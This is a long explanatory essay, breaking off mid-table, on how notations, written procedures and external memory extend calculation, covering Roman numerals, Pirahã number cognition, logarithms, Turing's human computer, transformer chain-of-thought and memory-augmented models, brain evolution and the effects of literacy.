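In *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, Schlimm and Neth (2008) used simulation to test the popular story that the Romans could hardly do arithmetic because their numerals were so bad. They wrote out step-by-step methods for adding and multiplying on paper in Roman and Arabic numerals, then counted the elementary operations in each: reading a symbol, shifting attention, recalling a fact, holding an intermediate result, and writing or deleting a mark.

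According to De Cruz and colleagues' summary of the results, the Roman methods needed many more reading and writing steps but put little strain on working memory. The Hindu-Arabic methods took fewer steps on paper and relied more on memorized facts and mental work. Schlimm and Neth call the two systems "computationally similar" but acknowledge that many people dispute this.

The extra steps come mostly from the length of the numerals. Below 1,000, a Roman numeral in additive form has about 7.5 symbols on average and a Hindu-Arabic one about 2.9, although some common round numbers are shorter in Roman numerals, such as M for 1000. Longer numerals are only a nuisance when adding, but they make a much larger difference when multiplying, because each symbol in one number must be multiplied by each symbol in the other. In Zhang and Norman's example, 73 × 27 takes four small products in Hindu-Arabic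 numerals and 30 as LXXIII × XXVII, although most of the 30 are as simple as X × X = C, and many are repeats.

"Similar" therefore seems too generous for multiplication if speed is what matters. The simulations also compare methods, not just numerals. People have refined the Hindu-Arabic methods over centuries to reduce writing, whereas Schlimm and Neth devised the Roman ones themselves. We can't tell whether any Roman worked that way, because there is no direct evidence of how people used Roman numerals for basic arithmetic, according to Stephen Chrisomalis, an anthropologist who studies numerals.

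Romans could calculate on counting boards instead of on paper, moving pebbles or counters between lines that stood for ones, fives, tens and so on. Roman numerals suit such a board well, because each symbol corresponds to a counter on a particular line and the numeral only has to record the result. *How did the Romans Calculate?*, a page from the Canadian mathematics institute PIMS, notes that Europeans went on using the boards long after Hindu-Arabic numerals arrived, and that a German textbook still taught them in 1550.

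Roman numerals therefore did not make arithmetic impossible, though they may have made written multiplication slow enough that people preferred another tool. The fact that arithmetic was still possible supports the suspicion that external aids get too much credit. De Cruz and colleagues mention a claim that the average teenager in a Western country today is far better with numbers than an educated adult in antiquity. If Schlimm and Neth are even roughly right, numerals can't explain all of that gap, and schooling may explain much of the rest.

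### Learning an invented notation

Almost every adult who could take part in an experiment has used Hindu-Arabic numerals since childhood, so comparing them directly with Roman numerals would prove little. Some psychologists have avoided this problem by inventing notations that are new to all participants.

In *Learning Number Notations*, Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025) taught 204 adults an unfamiliar base-3 number system with three symbols. Half learned a sign-value system, in which a symbol has the same value wherever it appears, as in Roman numerals. The others learned a place-value system, in which a symbol's value depends on its position. Five would be written with one symbol for three and two symbols for one in a sign-value system, and as a 1 in the threes position followed by a 2 in a place-value system. Without being told the rules, participants watched the first twelve numerals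 appear in order 60 times, with each numeral shown for half a second. They then saw pairs of numerals and chose the larger in each pair.

The sign-value group chose correctly 89% of the time on numerals they had already seen, and the place-value group 81%. On the next twelve numerals, which were new, they scored 85% and 76%, so both groups had worked out much of the system for themselves. Another 102 people, who watched strings in a random order, scored 53%, barely better than guessing. The sign-value group took about a tenth of a second longer on the familiar numerals, which might have helped their accuracy, but on the new ones the two groups were equally fast and the gap in accuracy was just as large.

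In an earlier experiment described by Weiers and colleagues, Krajcsi and Szabó (2012) used base 4 and explained the rules in full. Their participants, too, did better with the sign-value system at both comparing and adding numbers.

These results suggest that place value is harder to pick up, which fits its late appearance in history and the trouble children have with it. They are weaker evidence about which system is better for an expert. The participants in the 2025 study had 45 minutes, and neither experiment tested multiplication, where place value should help most. The place-value system that Weiers and colleagues used may also have lacked a zero, since its numerals had a reported average length of 2.38 symbols, which is what digits worth 1, 2 and 3 would produce.

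### Matching quantities without number words

To use any of these notations, a person must already be able to keep an exact number in mind. Spoken number words help people do this, but some languages have none. The best-documented example is Pirahã, spoken by about 700 people in the Brazilian Amazon.

Pirahã has three words for quantities, which earlier researchers translated as "one", "two" and "many". In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) tested these translations by showing speakers spools of thread and asking how many there were. When the researchers began with one spool and added more, every speaker used *hói* for one. When they began with ten and took spools away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean something closer to "few" or "fewer".

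In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that the Pirahã made mistakes even when they only had to match the number of objects in a line they could see, and that the mistakes grew with the size of the line. This raised the possibility that people without number words have no idea of exact quantity, so that seven and eight are the same to them. Frank and colleagues repeated his tasks with 14 Pirahã adults, who had to match a number of spools with a line of balloons. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later ran three of the tasks with 14 other Pirahã adults. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (Everett, 2013) compares the results.

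| Where the spools were | Correct, Frank and colleagues | Correct, Everett and Madora |
|---|---|---|
| In a line alongside the balloons | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| In the same line, but in uneven groups | 50 of 56 | not tested |
| In a line at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| In a line that the researchers then hid | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 | not tested |

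Frank and colleagues found that the Pirahã did badly at matching a line of spools with a line of balloons at right angles to it, even though the spools stayed in view. Summaries of this work often say that the Pirahã can match what they see and fail when they have to remember, which isn't quite right. When the two lines run side by side, a person can put one balloon opposite each spool without knowing how many there are. When one line points away from her, she has to carry the quantity from one place to another. She could do that with a number word, or by keeping her place with her fingers or eyes, but the Pirahã had no such words and no practice with the other methods.

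The near-perfect score on the easiest task is the least certain result in the table. Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's participants did worse because he used batteries on an uneven surface, where they could roll. But Everett and Madora used spools on a table, and their participants still scored only 32 out of 56. Everett thinks differences between villages may explain the discrepancy. It is therefore uncertain whether people without number words can reliably match large quantities exactly, even in the best conditions.

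The failures on the harder tasks are better established, since all three studies found them. With four or more objects, Pirahã participants typically missed by around 15% of the quantity, as one would expect if they were estimating rather than guessing at random. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) reports that English speakers do much the same when they are prevented from counting.

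Roman and Hindu-Arabic numerals can record the same number, but they differ in how much work a calculation takes. A person with no number words and no other way of keeping count loses the exact number before the calculation begins. After seeing a row of eight spools, they have only an impression of "about eight". The impression and the row are not what Larkin and Simon call informationally equivalent, because nobody can recover the exact row from the impression.

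### Multiplying by adding

In step 2 of Zhang and Norman's method, a person who is multiplying adds the powers of ten. Logarithms extend this addition to the whole number. The Scottish landowner John Napier published the first tables of logarithms in 1614, and the English mathematician Henry Briggs soon produced a base-10 version.

The logarithm of a number, in this version, is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. The logarithm of 100 is 2, because 10² = 100, and numbers between the whole powers of ten have logarithms with decimals. Since 10ᵃ × 10ᵇ = 10ᵃ⁺ᵇ, it follows that

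log (x × y) = log x + log y.

A person with a printed table can therefore replace a multiplication with an addition. For 306 × 238, the product that takes most people pencil and paper, she proceeds like this:

1. Look up the logarithm of 306, which is 2.4857.
2. Look up the logarithm of 238, which is 2.3766.
3. Add them: 4.8623.
4. Find the number whose logarithm is 0.8623. It is 7.283. The 4 in front means that she must multiply this by 10⁴, so the answer is 72,830.

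The exact product is 72,828. The small error comes from rounding in the four-figure table, so the two notations are informationally equivalent only up to the table's precision. Astronomers and navigators could accept the error or buy a table with more figures.

Logarithms save little work when multiplying three-digit numbers. But multiplying two seven-digit numbers takes 49 small products by ordinary long multiplication, and with logarithms it still takes only two look-ups, one addition and one reverse look-up. Other people had already done the rest of the work. For his table of 1624, Briggs and his helpers calculated the logarithms of 30,000 numbers by hand to 14 decimal places.

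Logarithms are very useful for roots but not for addition, because there is no easy way to get the logarithm of a sum from the logarithms of its parts. Norman's stage performers needed years of practice to extract cube roots in their heads. To find the cube root of 306, a clerk with a table looks up the logarithm of 306, which is 2.4857, divides it by three to get 0.8286, and looks up the number with that logarithm, 6.739.

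## Written procedures and the limits of a finite mind

A clerk with a table of logarithms relies on answers that other people have already worked out. A person doing long multiplication needs only a procedure and the products of single digits. She can multiply numbers of any length because she writes down each result as she gets it and keeps only a few digits in mind.

### Long multiplication, one step at a time

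To multiply 735 by 278 on paper, a person multiplies 735 by 8, by 70 and by 200, then adds the results. The person works from right to left, starting the second row with one zero and the third with two.

| What she works out | What she writes | What she carries | The row so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 = 40 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 × 3 + 4 = 28 | 8 | 2 | 80 |
| 8 × 7 + 2 = 58 | 58 | nothing | 5,880 |
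| 7 × 5 = 35 | 5 | 3 | 50 |
| 7 × 3 + 3 = 24 | 4 | 2 | 450 |
| 7 × 7 + 2 = 51 | 51 | nothing | 51,450 |
| 2 × 5 = 10 | 0 | 1 | 000 |
| 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 | 7 | nothing | 7,000 |
| 2 × 7 = 14 | 14 | nothing | 147,000 |

She then adds 5,880 + 51,450 + 147,000 column by column, carrying a 1 four times, and gets 204,330.

By the end there are 27 digits on the page, but she has held in her head only one small product and one carry at a time, along with her place in the procedure. The largest result she can get while filling in a row is 9 × 9 plus a carry of 8, which is 89, whether the numbers have three digits or a hundred. Adding a hundred rows at once could produce larger carries, but she can add them two at a time and never carry more than 1.

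Without paper, she has more to remember as the numbers get longer. When she starts on 735 × 200, she has to remember 735, the 2 she hasn't used yet and the total so far, 57,330. That is nine digits before she begins the next product, and few people can repeat ten random letters. With two ten-digit numbers, she would have about 30 digits to remember at the same stage.

### Turing's human computer

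In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1936) asked what such a person could calculate by following rules. (The Entscheidungsproblem is the problem in logic of whether a general procedure could decide if any given formula is provable.) Turing justified his answer by the fact that "the human memory is necessarily limited".

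Turing imagined the computer working on paper ruled into squares, with one symbol in each. Schoolchildren use such paper in two dimensions, but he argued that a single long strip, or tape, would do. He then made several assumptions about the person:

- He uses a finite number of different symbols. With infinitely many, some would look almost the same.
- He can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a row has 15 nines or 16.
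- He has a finite number of states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, he would confuse some of them.
- In one step he changes at most one symbol, or shifts his attention to squares a limited distance away.

In Turing's account, the symbols a person sees and his state of mind together determine what he does next. During a multiplication, for example, one state of mind might be "multiplying by 8, with 4 to carry". Turing concluded that a machine could do the same work if it had one internal condition for each state of mind. This machine, now called a Turing machine, has a finite controller that follows fixed rules and a tape that never runs out. Turing says the limit on states of mind has little effect on what the person can compute, because he can write more symbols instead of holding a more complicated thought.

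Turing also showed that a calculation does not require a lasting state of mind. A human computer can stop work, forget all about it, and continue later if he has left himself a note of instructions. In Turing's extreme case, the person does one step at a sitting and then writes a note for the next, so the paper holds everything about the progress of the calculation. A language model is in much the same position as this person at the start of each session.

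According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, this definition of computation makes the paper the founding work of modern computer science. Turing admitted that his case for the definition ultimately rested on intuition. The logician Kurt Gödel later objected that a mind keeps developing, so the number of its states might grow without limit. Turing also assumed an idealized human computer who never makes a mistake or gets tired.

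### Brackets inside brackets

Matching brackets is a simple example of what the tape adds. Suppose a device reads a row of brackets from left to right and must determine whether every opening bracket has a partner. It has 100 internal states and can't write anything down.

A device with only 100 states cannot check whether brackets match at every depth. There are 101 rows of opening brackets with lengths from 0 to 100, so two rows of different lengths, say 40 and 70, must leave the device in the same state. If 40 closing brackets follow, it will give the same verdict in both cases. But in the first case the brackets match, and in the second 30 are still open, so one of the verdicts is wrong. The argument works for any finite number of states. Doubling the number of states lets the device count to about twice the depth, but it will still give wrong verdicts for some deeper rows.

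A device that can write on the row needs only this procedure:

1. Move right to the first closing bracket and cross it out.
2. Move left to the nearest opening bracket that is not crossed out, and cross it out too. If there is none, the brackets don't match.
3. Repeat until no closing brackets remain. If no opening brackets remain either, everything matches.

Three working states are enough for any depth, because the crossings-out serve as the record. One state is for looking right, one for looking left and one for the final check.

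This controller can only check brackets, but Turing also described a universal machine that can do the work of any other. Without changing its own rules, it reads another machine's rules from the tape and carries them out, much as a person can follow a written recipe for a dish she has never made. One fixed controller can therefore compute every computable function, given the right instructions on its tape. Such a controller can also be very small. In 2009, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols.

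Some limits remain however much paper a person has. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every possible machine, whether it will ever print a 0. Any real supply of paper is also finite, so strictly speaking a person with notebooks is still a finite-state device. In practice, though, a person who runs out of paper can buy more, which isn't possible with working memory.

Some calculations need no extra writing if the notation is right. A finite-state device can check an addition of any length when the numbers are written in columns, because it only has to store the carry from one column to the next. If the numbers are written one after another on a line, it would have to store the whole first number while reading the second, which its fixed memory can't do for numbers of any length.

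### Answering at once and writing out the steps

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel. But the number of layers is the same for long and short problems, so there may be too few for a long chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. If some widely believed conjectures hold, TC⁰ excludes some simple tasks, such as tracking the state of a finite-state machine through a long input or deciding whether a route connects two points in a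 network of one-way streets.

In a chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer and reads them back, using its context window much as a person uses a page. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much capability this adds, which depends on how the number of written tokens (words or parts of words) grows with the length of the input.

| Growth in written tokens | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can do |
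|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Slightly more at most |
| Linear | About 1,000 | Imitate any finite-state device |
| Quadratic | About 1,000,000 | Decide whether a route exists |
| Any fixed power of the length | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The transformer can't erase what it has written, so at each step it looks up the last symbol it wrote for the current square of the machine's tape. The proof assumes an idealized form of this lookup, a small change to the usual transformer design, and internal numbers that become slightly more precise as the text gets longer.

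Multiplying two numbers and matching brackets are both in TC⁰. The limit on what models can compute without writing steps therefore doesn't explain why they often get multiplication wrong when they answer directly.

### A fixed model with an external memory

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, gave an existing model something closer to Turing's tape. A model that reads at most 4,096 tokens, and always gives the same output for the same input, is a finite-state device. The computer scientist Dale Schuurmans took such a model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM with 540 billion weights, and connected it to a memory in which software could store and look up items. He did not change the weights. The system repeats this cycle:

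1. The software fetches the current instruction from memory and adds the symbol in the current square.
2. The model reads this prompt and replies with a symbol to write, a direction to move and the name of the next instruction.
3. The software stores the symbol, updates the position and fetches the next instruction.

Each prompt, like Turing's note of instructions, is enough for one step and leads to the next. Schuurmans used this cycle to simulate the 15-state universal machine. Only 29 different prompts can arise, so he ran all of them and checked that every reply was correct. If each step is correct, so is any sequence of steps, and the system can compute anything computable as long as its memory doesn't run out.

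This supports comparing a model with a harness to a person with paper, because in both cases a fixed controller gains a great deal from having a place to write. But the model here only has to pick the right reply out of 29, and a lookup table printed on a card could do that. The power comes from the memory and the loop. So the theorem can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, or to predict which of them would pass a safety threshold when given notes.

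Even 29 replies took some effort to get right. Schuurmans reports that some models failed, that he had to word the prompts carefully, and that he couldn't get reliable results from instructions like "if this, do that, otherwise do something else". A follow-up by Schuurmans and others, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), concedes that the extra software weakens the result. It reaches the same conclusion without an external memory.

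### What happens when the window is full

Later work has examined how much space the written steps need. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), by Qian Li and Yuyi Wang, proves that a transformer of one fixed size can compute any computable function if the prompt describes a suitable machine. Its context window has to be about as long as the tape the calculation uses, whereas earlier proofs seemed to need a window that grew with the number of steps. The window can therefore be much shorter for a long calculation that keeps reusing a small amount of tape.

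Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to the term "Turing complete" in such cases. A real model has a window of fixed length, so if longer problems need longer windows, the proof is about a family of models and not about any one of them. For a single model, what it can compute depends on what the software around it does when the text no longer fits:

| What the software does | What the system can compute |
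|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | No more than a finite-state device |
| Removes one token from the front for each one it adds at the end | Whatever a Turing machine can do with a tape about as long as the input |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Every computable function |

The first method is like giving a person one sheet of paper and having her replace what's on it with a short summary whenever it fills up. Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have a command that summarizes older text this way. They can also save files, so the limit applies only where a model depends on the summary alone. Cui and colleagues add that if the software can run ordinary computer programs, the whole system can compute anything computable, regardless of the model.

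In September 2026, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that written steps alone are not enough for one fixed transformer. If its internal numbers have a fixed precision, it can't do arithmetic correctly on expressions of unlimited length, because it eventually loses track of positions and rounds small values to zero. Greater precision doesn't fully solve the problem. In a transformer with L layers reading n tokens, changing one token before the last can alter the final output by at most a constant times

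(ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n,

which shrinks toward zero as n grows. But one digit in a long sum can change the answer completely.

Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent can avoid this. Their agent keeps the work in a memory and calls a transformer repeatedly, each time on a small piece. The agent resembles Turing's human computer, who can look at only a few squares at once. *Neural Paging* (2026), by Liang Chen and Qi Liu, gives a similar construction, with the tape stored in numbered blocks.

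A transformer can do some of its work without writing it down. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that pass the same text through their layers several times before writing anything, which is closer to mental arithmetic than to work on paper. Within limits, a transformer that makes ten such passes needs about a tenth of the window and a tenth of the written steps.

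### Finding the procedure, avoiding mistakes and finishing in time

A proof that some transformer can carry out a procedure doesn't show that training will produce that transformer, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. Multiplication is an example. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) finds that a transformer trained in the ordinary way doesn't learn to connect the distant digits it has to combine, while one trained by a different method, based on written steps, does. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to the layout. It puts the products of single digits in a two-dimensional grid, where each step involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers can then do the multiplication. Two-dimensional paper may therefore make a procedure much easier to learn, even though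 Turing was right that it is never essential.

In both cases the researchers supplied something the model had not found for itself. People rarely invent long multiplication either, and most learn it from a teacher. Sometimes a procedure can go in the prompt. In *Large Language Models* (2026), a model without instructions got one of three products right, giving 299 × 89 as 26,911 instead of 26,611. With a worked example of the method, it got all three right. Three products are too few to measure the benefit, but the model's weights were the same both times.

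The theorems also assume that every step is correct. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini that could run code. Newer models have replaced most of these and may do better.

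Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models, which had to answer at once and without tools. The best got 61% right and the worst 25%. Problems with more carries were harder. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, but over the whole test its wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1%. It seems to have estimated the size of the answers well without working them out exactly. All five models are far smaller than the leading ones, so their scores are weak evidence of how the leading models would do.

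Writing out the steps and using a memory reduces such errors without removing them. Qiao and colleagues tested a version of their agent on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. One call to the model chose the next operation, another carried it out, and simple software wrote the result back into the expression. In theory such an agent can carry out any computation, but with the model GLM4.5-air it got 216 expressions wrong, compared with 352 for the model alone. Of the agent's 216 failures, 60 came from choosing the wrong operation, 66 from arithmetic mistakes, and 90 from output that was cut short or in the wrong format. On short expressions the agents sometimes did no better than the models alone, or did worse, because each extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

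Time also limits what a person can do with a written procedure. Multiplying two thousand-digit numbers by the school method takes a million small products. At two seconds each, a person would need 23 days without sleep, and one slip per thousand products would leave about a thousand errors. Other computable problems may take far longer. Merrill and Sabharwal think the number of written steps in their strongest result is probably impractical for a large transformer. Schuurmans's system is slower still, because it calls a model with 540 billion weights each time the machine it imitates reads a square of its tape.

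## What literacy changes in the person

Turing's human computer can already read symbols and follow rules when he starts work, and he stays the same as his written record grows. Real people spend years learning to read and calculate before paper is much use to them. That learning matters to the first claim in the argument from precedent, that human brains stayed much the same while the aids appeared.

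That claim could be about the genes and anatomy people are born with, or about the connections that form in the brain as a person learns. It could also be about reasoning in general, because some scholars have argued that people who can read think differently from people who can't. The evidence supports a different answer in each case.

### The shape and size of the brain

Brains don't fossilize, but the inside of a skull keeps the rough form of the brain it held. For *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz scanned 20 *Homo sapiens* skulls from different periods. Brain size was within the range of people today by 300,000 years ago, but the rounded shape came later, developing gradually and reaching its present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Since the roundness develops in each person around birth, when the brain is growing fast, they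 think genetic changes in early brain development were responsible. *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, a post about the study, adds that only the fossils younger than 35,000 years have the same rounded form as living people.

Zollikofer and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, argue instead that the brain has hardly evolved in 200,000 years. They restored skulls from Herto in Ethiopia, where people 160,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but differently shaped braincases. The children's braincases looked much like those of children today, and the difference appeared only as the face and the base of the skull kept growing. On this reading, the face changed, perhaps because people chewed or breathed differently.

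The disagreement matters little for the question of writing, because even the latest date puts the last change in shape about 30,000 years before the first clay tablets.

A change in brain size might be much more recent. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) collected measurements of 985 skulls from the last ten million years and used a statistical method to find when the trend in brain size changed. Brains grew for most of the last two million years, but they found a steep fall that began about 3,000 years ago, with a margin of error from 1,000 to 5,000 years ago. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and they suggest that people needed less of it once they could rely on what others in a large group knew, and that writing may have strengthened the effect. They compare this to fungus-growing ants, among which the species with larger colonies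 have smaller brains.

If this is correct, external records helped to change the inherited brain by letting it shrink. But Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, point out that only 23 of the skulls date from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, while more than half belong to the last century. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, which adopted farming and formed states at different times. When they averaged the skulls within each hundred years, so that the recent ones no longer dominated, the bend in the trend disappeared. They conclude that brain size has been stable for 300,000 years.

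DeSilva and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that such averages give one unusual skull from a century with few skulls as much weight as hundreds from a century with many. They dropped a disputed collection and added 13 skulls from the period with few. In the revised data, *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the last Ice Age average 1,458 cubic centimeters, and recent ones average 1,304. They also cite nearly 90 years of other studies that found a decrease, including one of about 14,000 skulls.

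That is good evidence that brains are somewhat smaller than they were in the Ice Age, but not of when they shrank. The reply finds a clear difference between skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago, but a decrease 10,000 years ago would also produce one, since the older group includes all the Ice Age skulls. The paleoanthropologist Christopher Stringer, in *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, puts the decrease within the past 10,000 to 20,000 years and attributes some of it to smaller bodies. However, DeSilva and colleagues cite an estimate that the loss of about five kilograms in body weight would account for only 22 cubic centimeters of the decrease.

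Writing is an unlikely cause of the brain shrinkage. Hardly anyone could read 3,000 years ago, and the 2021 paper mentions that brains also shrank among hunter-gatherers who never took up farming. A smaller brain also would not explain why people became able to do more, so if the shrinkage is real, external aids account for more of that gain.

### Natural selection in the last ten thousand years

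Skulls can't show whether selection changed the brain without changing its size or shape. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for selection directly in DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years.

A gene variant can become more common because it helps the people who carry it, or because people who happen to carry it move in. To tell these apart, the researchers used the genetic similarity between every pair of people to predict how common each variant should be, then tested whether adding the date at which people lived improved the prediction. For variants linked to height, for example, a plain comparison over time appeared to show an overwhelming trend, but it vanished once the researchers allowed for ancestry.

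Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where selection is more than 99% probable. A variant that greatly raises the risk of celiac disease went from a frequency of about zero to about 20% in the last 4,000 years. Evolution is therefore fast enough to have changed people since writing was invented. But the researchers also estimate that steady selection in one direction accounts for only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency.

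The findings on cognitive traits rest on polygenic scores, which add up thousands of genetic variants, each with a small weight, to predict a trait in people living today. Over ten thousand years, the score for results on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the score for years of schooling by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. A standard deviation here measures how much the polygenic scores vary among people now. It isn't equivalent to 15 IQ points, because the scores predict only a small part of the differences in people's test results. The researchers found no sign of selection on brain volume, which has some genetic overlap with schooling.

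Migration in Europe might have distorted the result for schooling. A repeat analysis therefore used weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history is separate, and the trend remained. It also appeared, more weakly, with weights from comparisons within families.

The researchers claim that selection acted on these variants, not that people became more intelligent. Nobody could have measured years of schooling in a society without schools, and a variant that helps a child stay in school today may have done something quite different for a Bronze Age farmer. Many of the same variants are also associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. The researchers couldn't separate the part of the schooling score that reflects cognitive skill from the part that reflects other things, such as temperament. In Iceland, selection has lowered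 the schooling score over the last century.

Even if the scores did track ability, the trend in them would be too early to explain most of the gain that people attribute to notation and records. The trend occurred mostly before about 2,000 years ago and then faded toward zero. Decimal numerals, the printing press, tables of logarithms and mass schooling all came later.

Ancient-DNA studies of selection have also mostly been limited to Europe, as Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) note in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*. Their own tests covered 7,244 people in five regions and found 31 clear signals of selection. Writing developed in China and Mesoamerica too, and we can infer little about those regions from a result for West Eurasia.

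### How a brain learns to read

When a person learns to read, a patch of the brain low on the left side, toward the back, comes to respond strongly to written words. Neuroscientists call it the visual word form area. It lies in nearly the same place in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese, which makes it look innate.

It can't be an organ that evolved for reading. Writing has existed for fewer than 200 generations, and most families have had readers for only a handful of those. Selection can spread a single useful variant in that time, as the celiac case shows, but only if it matters to a large share of the population, and reading didn't matter to that many people. Besides, people whose ancestors never wrote learn to read as well as anyone. In the 1820s a Cherokee silversmith named Sequoyah, who could not read English, completed a script for his own language, and within a few years a great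 many Cherokee were reading it.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed instead that reading takes over tissue that evolved for something else. The patch is part of the visual system that recognizes objects, and it has connections to the areas that handle language. Readers have to tell small shapes apart quickly and link them to sounds, so the brain learns to recognize letters in the place best connected for doing both. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) found support for this when they scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The children's brain connections at five predicted where the word area would be at eight.

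For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal, of whom 31 had learned to read as children, 22 as adults and 10 not at all. As expected, readers responded more strongly to written words in the word area. They also responded more strongly to other images in early visual regions, and to speech in a region that processes speech sounds. Most of these differences also appeared in people who learned as adults, so most don't depend on learning to read in childhood.

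Ten people is a small group, and adults who never learned to read usually differ from readers in other ways, such as poverty in childhood. Following the same people while they learn avoids some of that problem. Michael Skeide and colleagues (2017) did this in villages near the Indian city of Lucknow. They scanned 30 Hindi-speaking adults who could not read, then gave 21 of them six months of lessons. In the learners, activity in part of the visual cortex became more closely synchronized with activity in two deeper structures that help direct sight and attention. The nine who had no lessons showed no such change.

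The Indian work also corrected parts of the earlier study. Dehaene and colleagues had found that in readers, the word area responded slightly less to faces, as if letters had displaced them. Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues (2019) compared about 90 adults with different levels of literacy and found no such loss. In a later study (2022), they gave six months of lessons to 22 people who could not read. They found no stronger response to speech afterwards, but they did find closer connections between regions that handle speech sounds and regions that control the movements of writing.

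The disagreement about speech may come from the difference in scripts. Portuguese uses an alphabet, whose letters mostly stand for single sounds, while a basic character in the Hindi script stands for a consonant together with a vowel. Older experiments without scanners support this explanation. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues asked Portuguese adults to drop or add the first sound of a made-up word. Those who had never learned to read managed it about a fifth of the time, and those who had learned as adults about 70% of the time. But when Charles Read and colleagues (1986) gave a similar task to adults in China, people who could read only Chinese characters also did badly, while those who had also learned an alphabetic spelling of Chinese did well. So people seem to learn to hear words as strings of separate sounds by learning an alphabet, even though hearing them this way feels natural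 to most people reading this in English.

### Whether readers reason differently

A much bolder idea is that literacy changes reasoning as a whole. Goody and Watt suggested in 1963 that formal logic depended on writing, because writing lets people examine the form of a statement apart from who said it and why. In 1977 Goody extended the argument to lists and tables. Someone who draws up a table has to decide where each item goes, including items that nobody would have to classify in conversation.

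The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria seemed to have direct evidence. In 1931 and 1932 he traveled to Central Asia, where the government was introducing schools and collective farms. He told peasants who could not read that all bears in the Far North, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. He then asked what color the bears there were. Typically they declined to answer. One man said he had seen a black bear and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen. When Luria showed them a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which did not belong, many wouldn't remove the log, since the tools are no use without wood. People who had taken even short courses mostly answered as Luria expected.

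These answers are weaker evidence than they look. The man who mentioned the black bear was refusing to take a stranger's word for a fact, and his reason was logical. When Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris (2005) told unschooled adults in Brazil that a similar puzzle was about a distant planet, they more often accepted the premises and reasoned from them correctly. Luria also couldn't separate the effects of reading from those of other new experiences, because the people who had taken courses had also sat in classrooms and answered teachers' questions, and many had gone to meetings to plan farm work.

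### A script learned at home

To separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, researchers need to study people who learned to read outside school. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found such people among the Vai of northwestern Liberia and published their results in *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981).

A Vai man named Momolu Duwalu Bukele devised a script in the 1830s. It has about 200 characters, each representing a syllable. Men learned it from a friend or relative, often within a few months, and used it for letters and accounts. Other Vai learned to read Arabic in Qur'anic classes, mostly by memorizing scripture, and some learned English in government or mission schools. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare men who read only Vai, men who read only Arabic, men who read both, people with English schooling, and men and women who couldn't read at all.

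Scribner and Cole first tested the general abilities that literacy was supposed to improve, using logic puzzles like Luria's, sorting tasks and memory for lists of words. Then they watched what Vai readers did with their script and designed further tasks that used the same skills.

| Task | Who did better than people who couldn't read |
|---|---|
| Solving logic puzzles and explaining the answer | People with English schooling |
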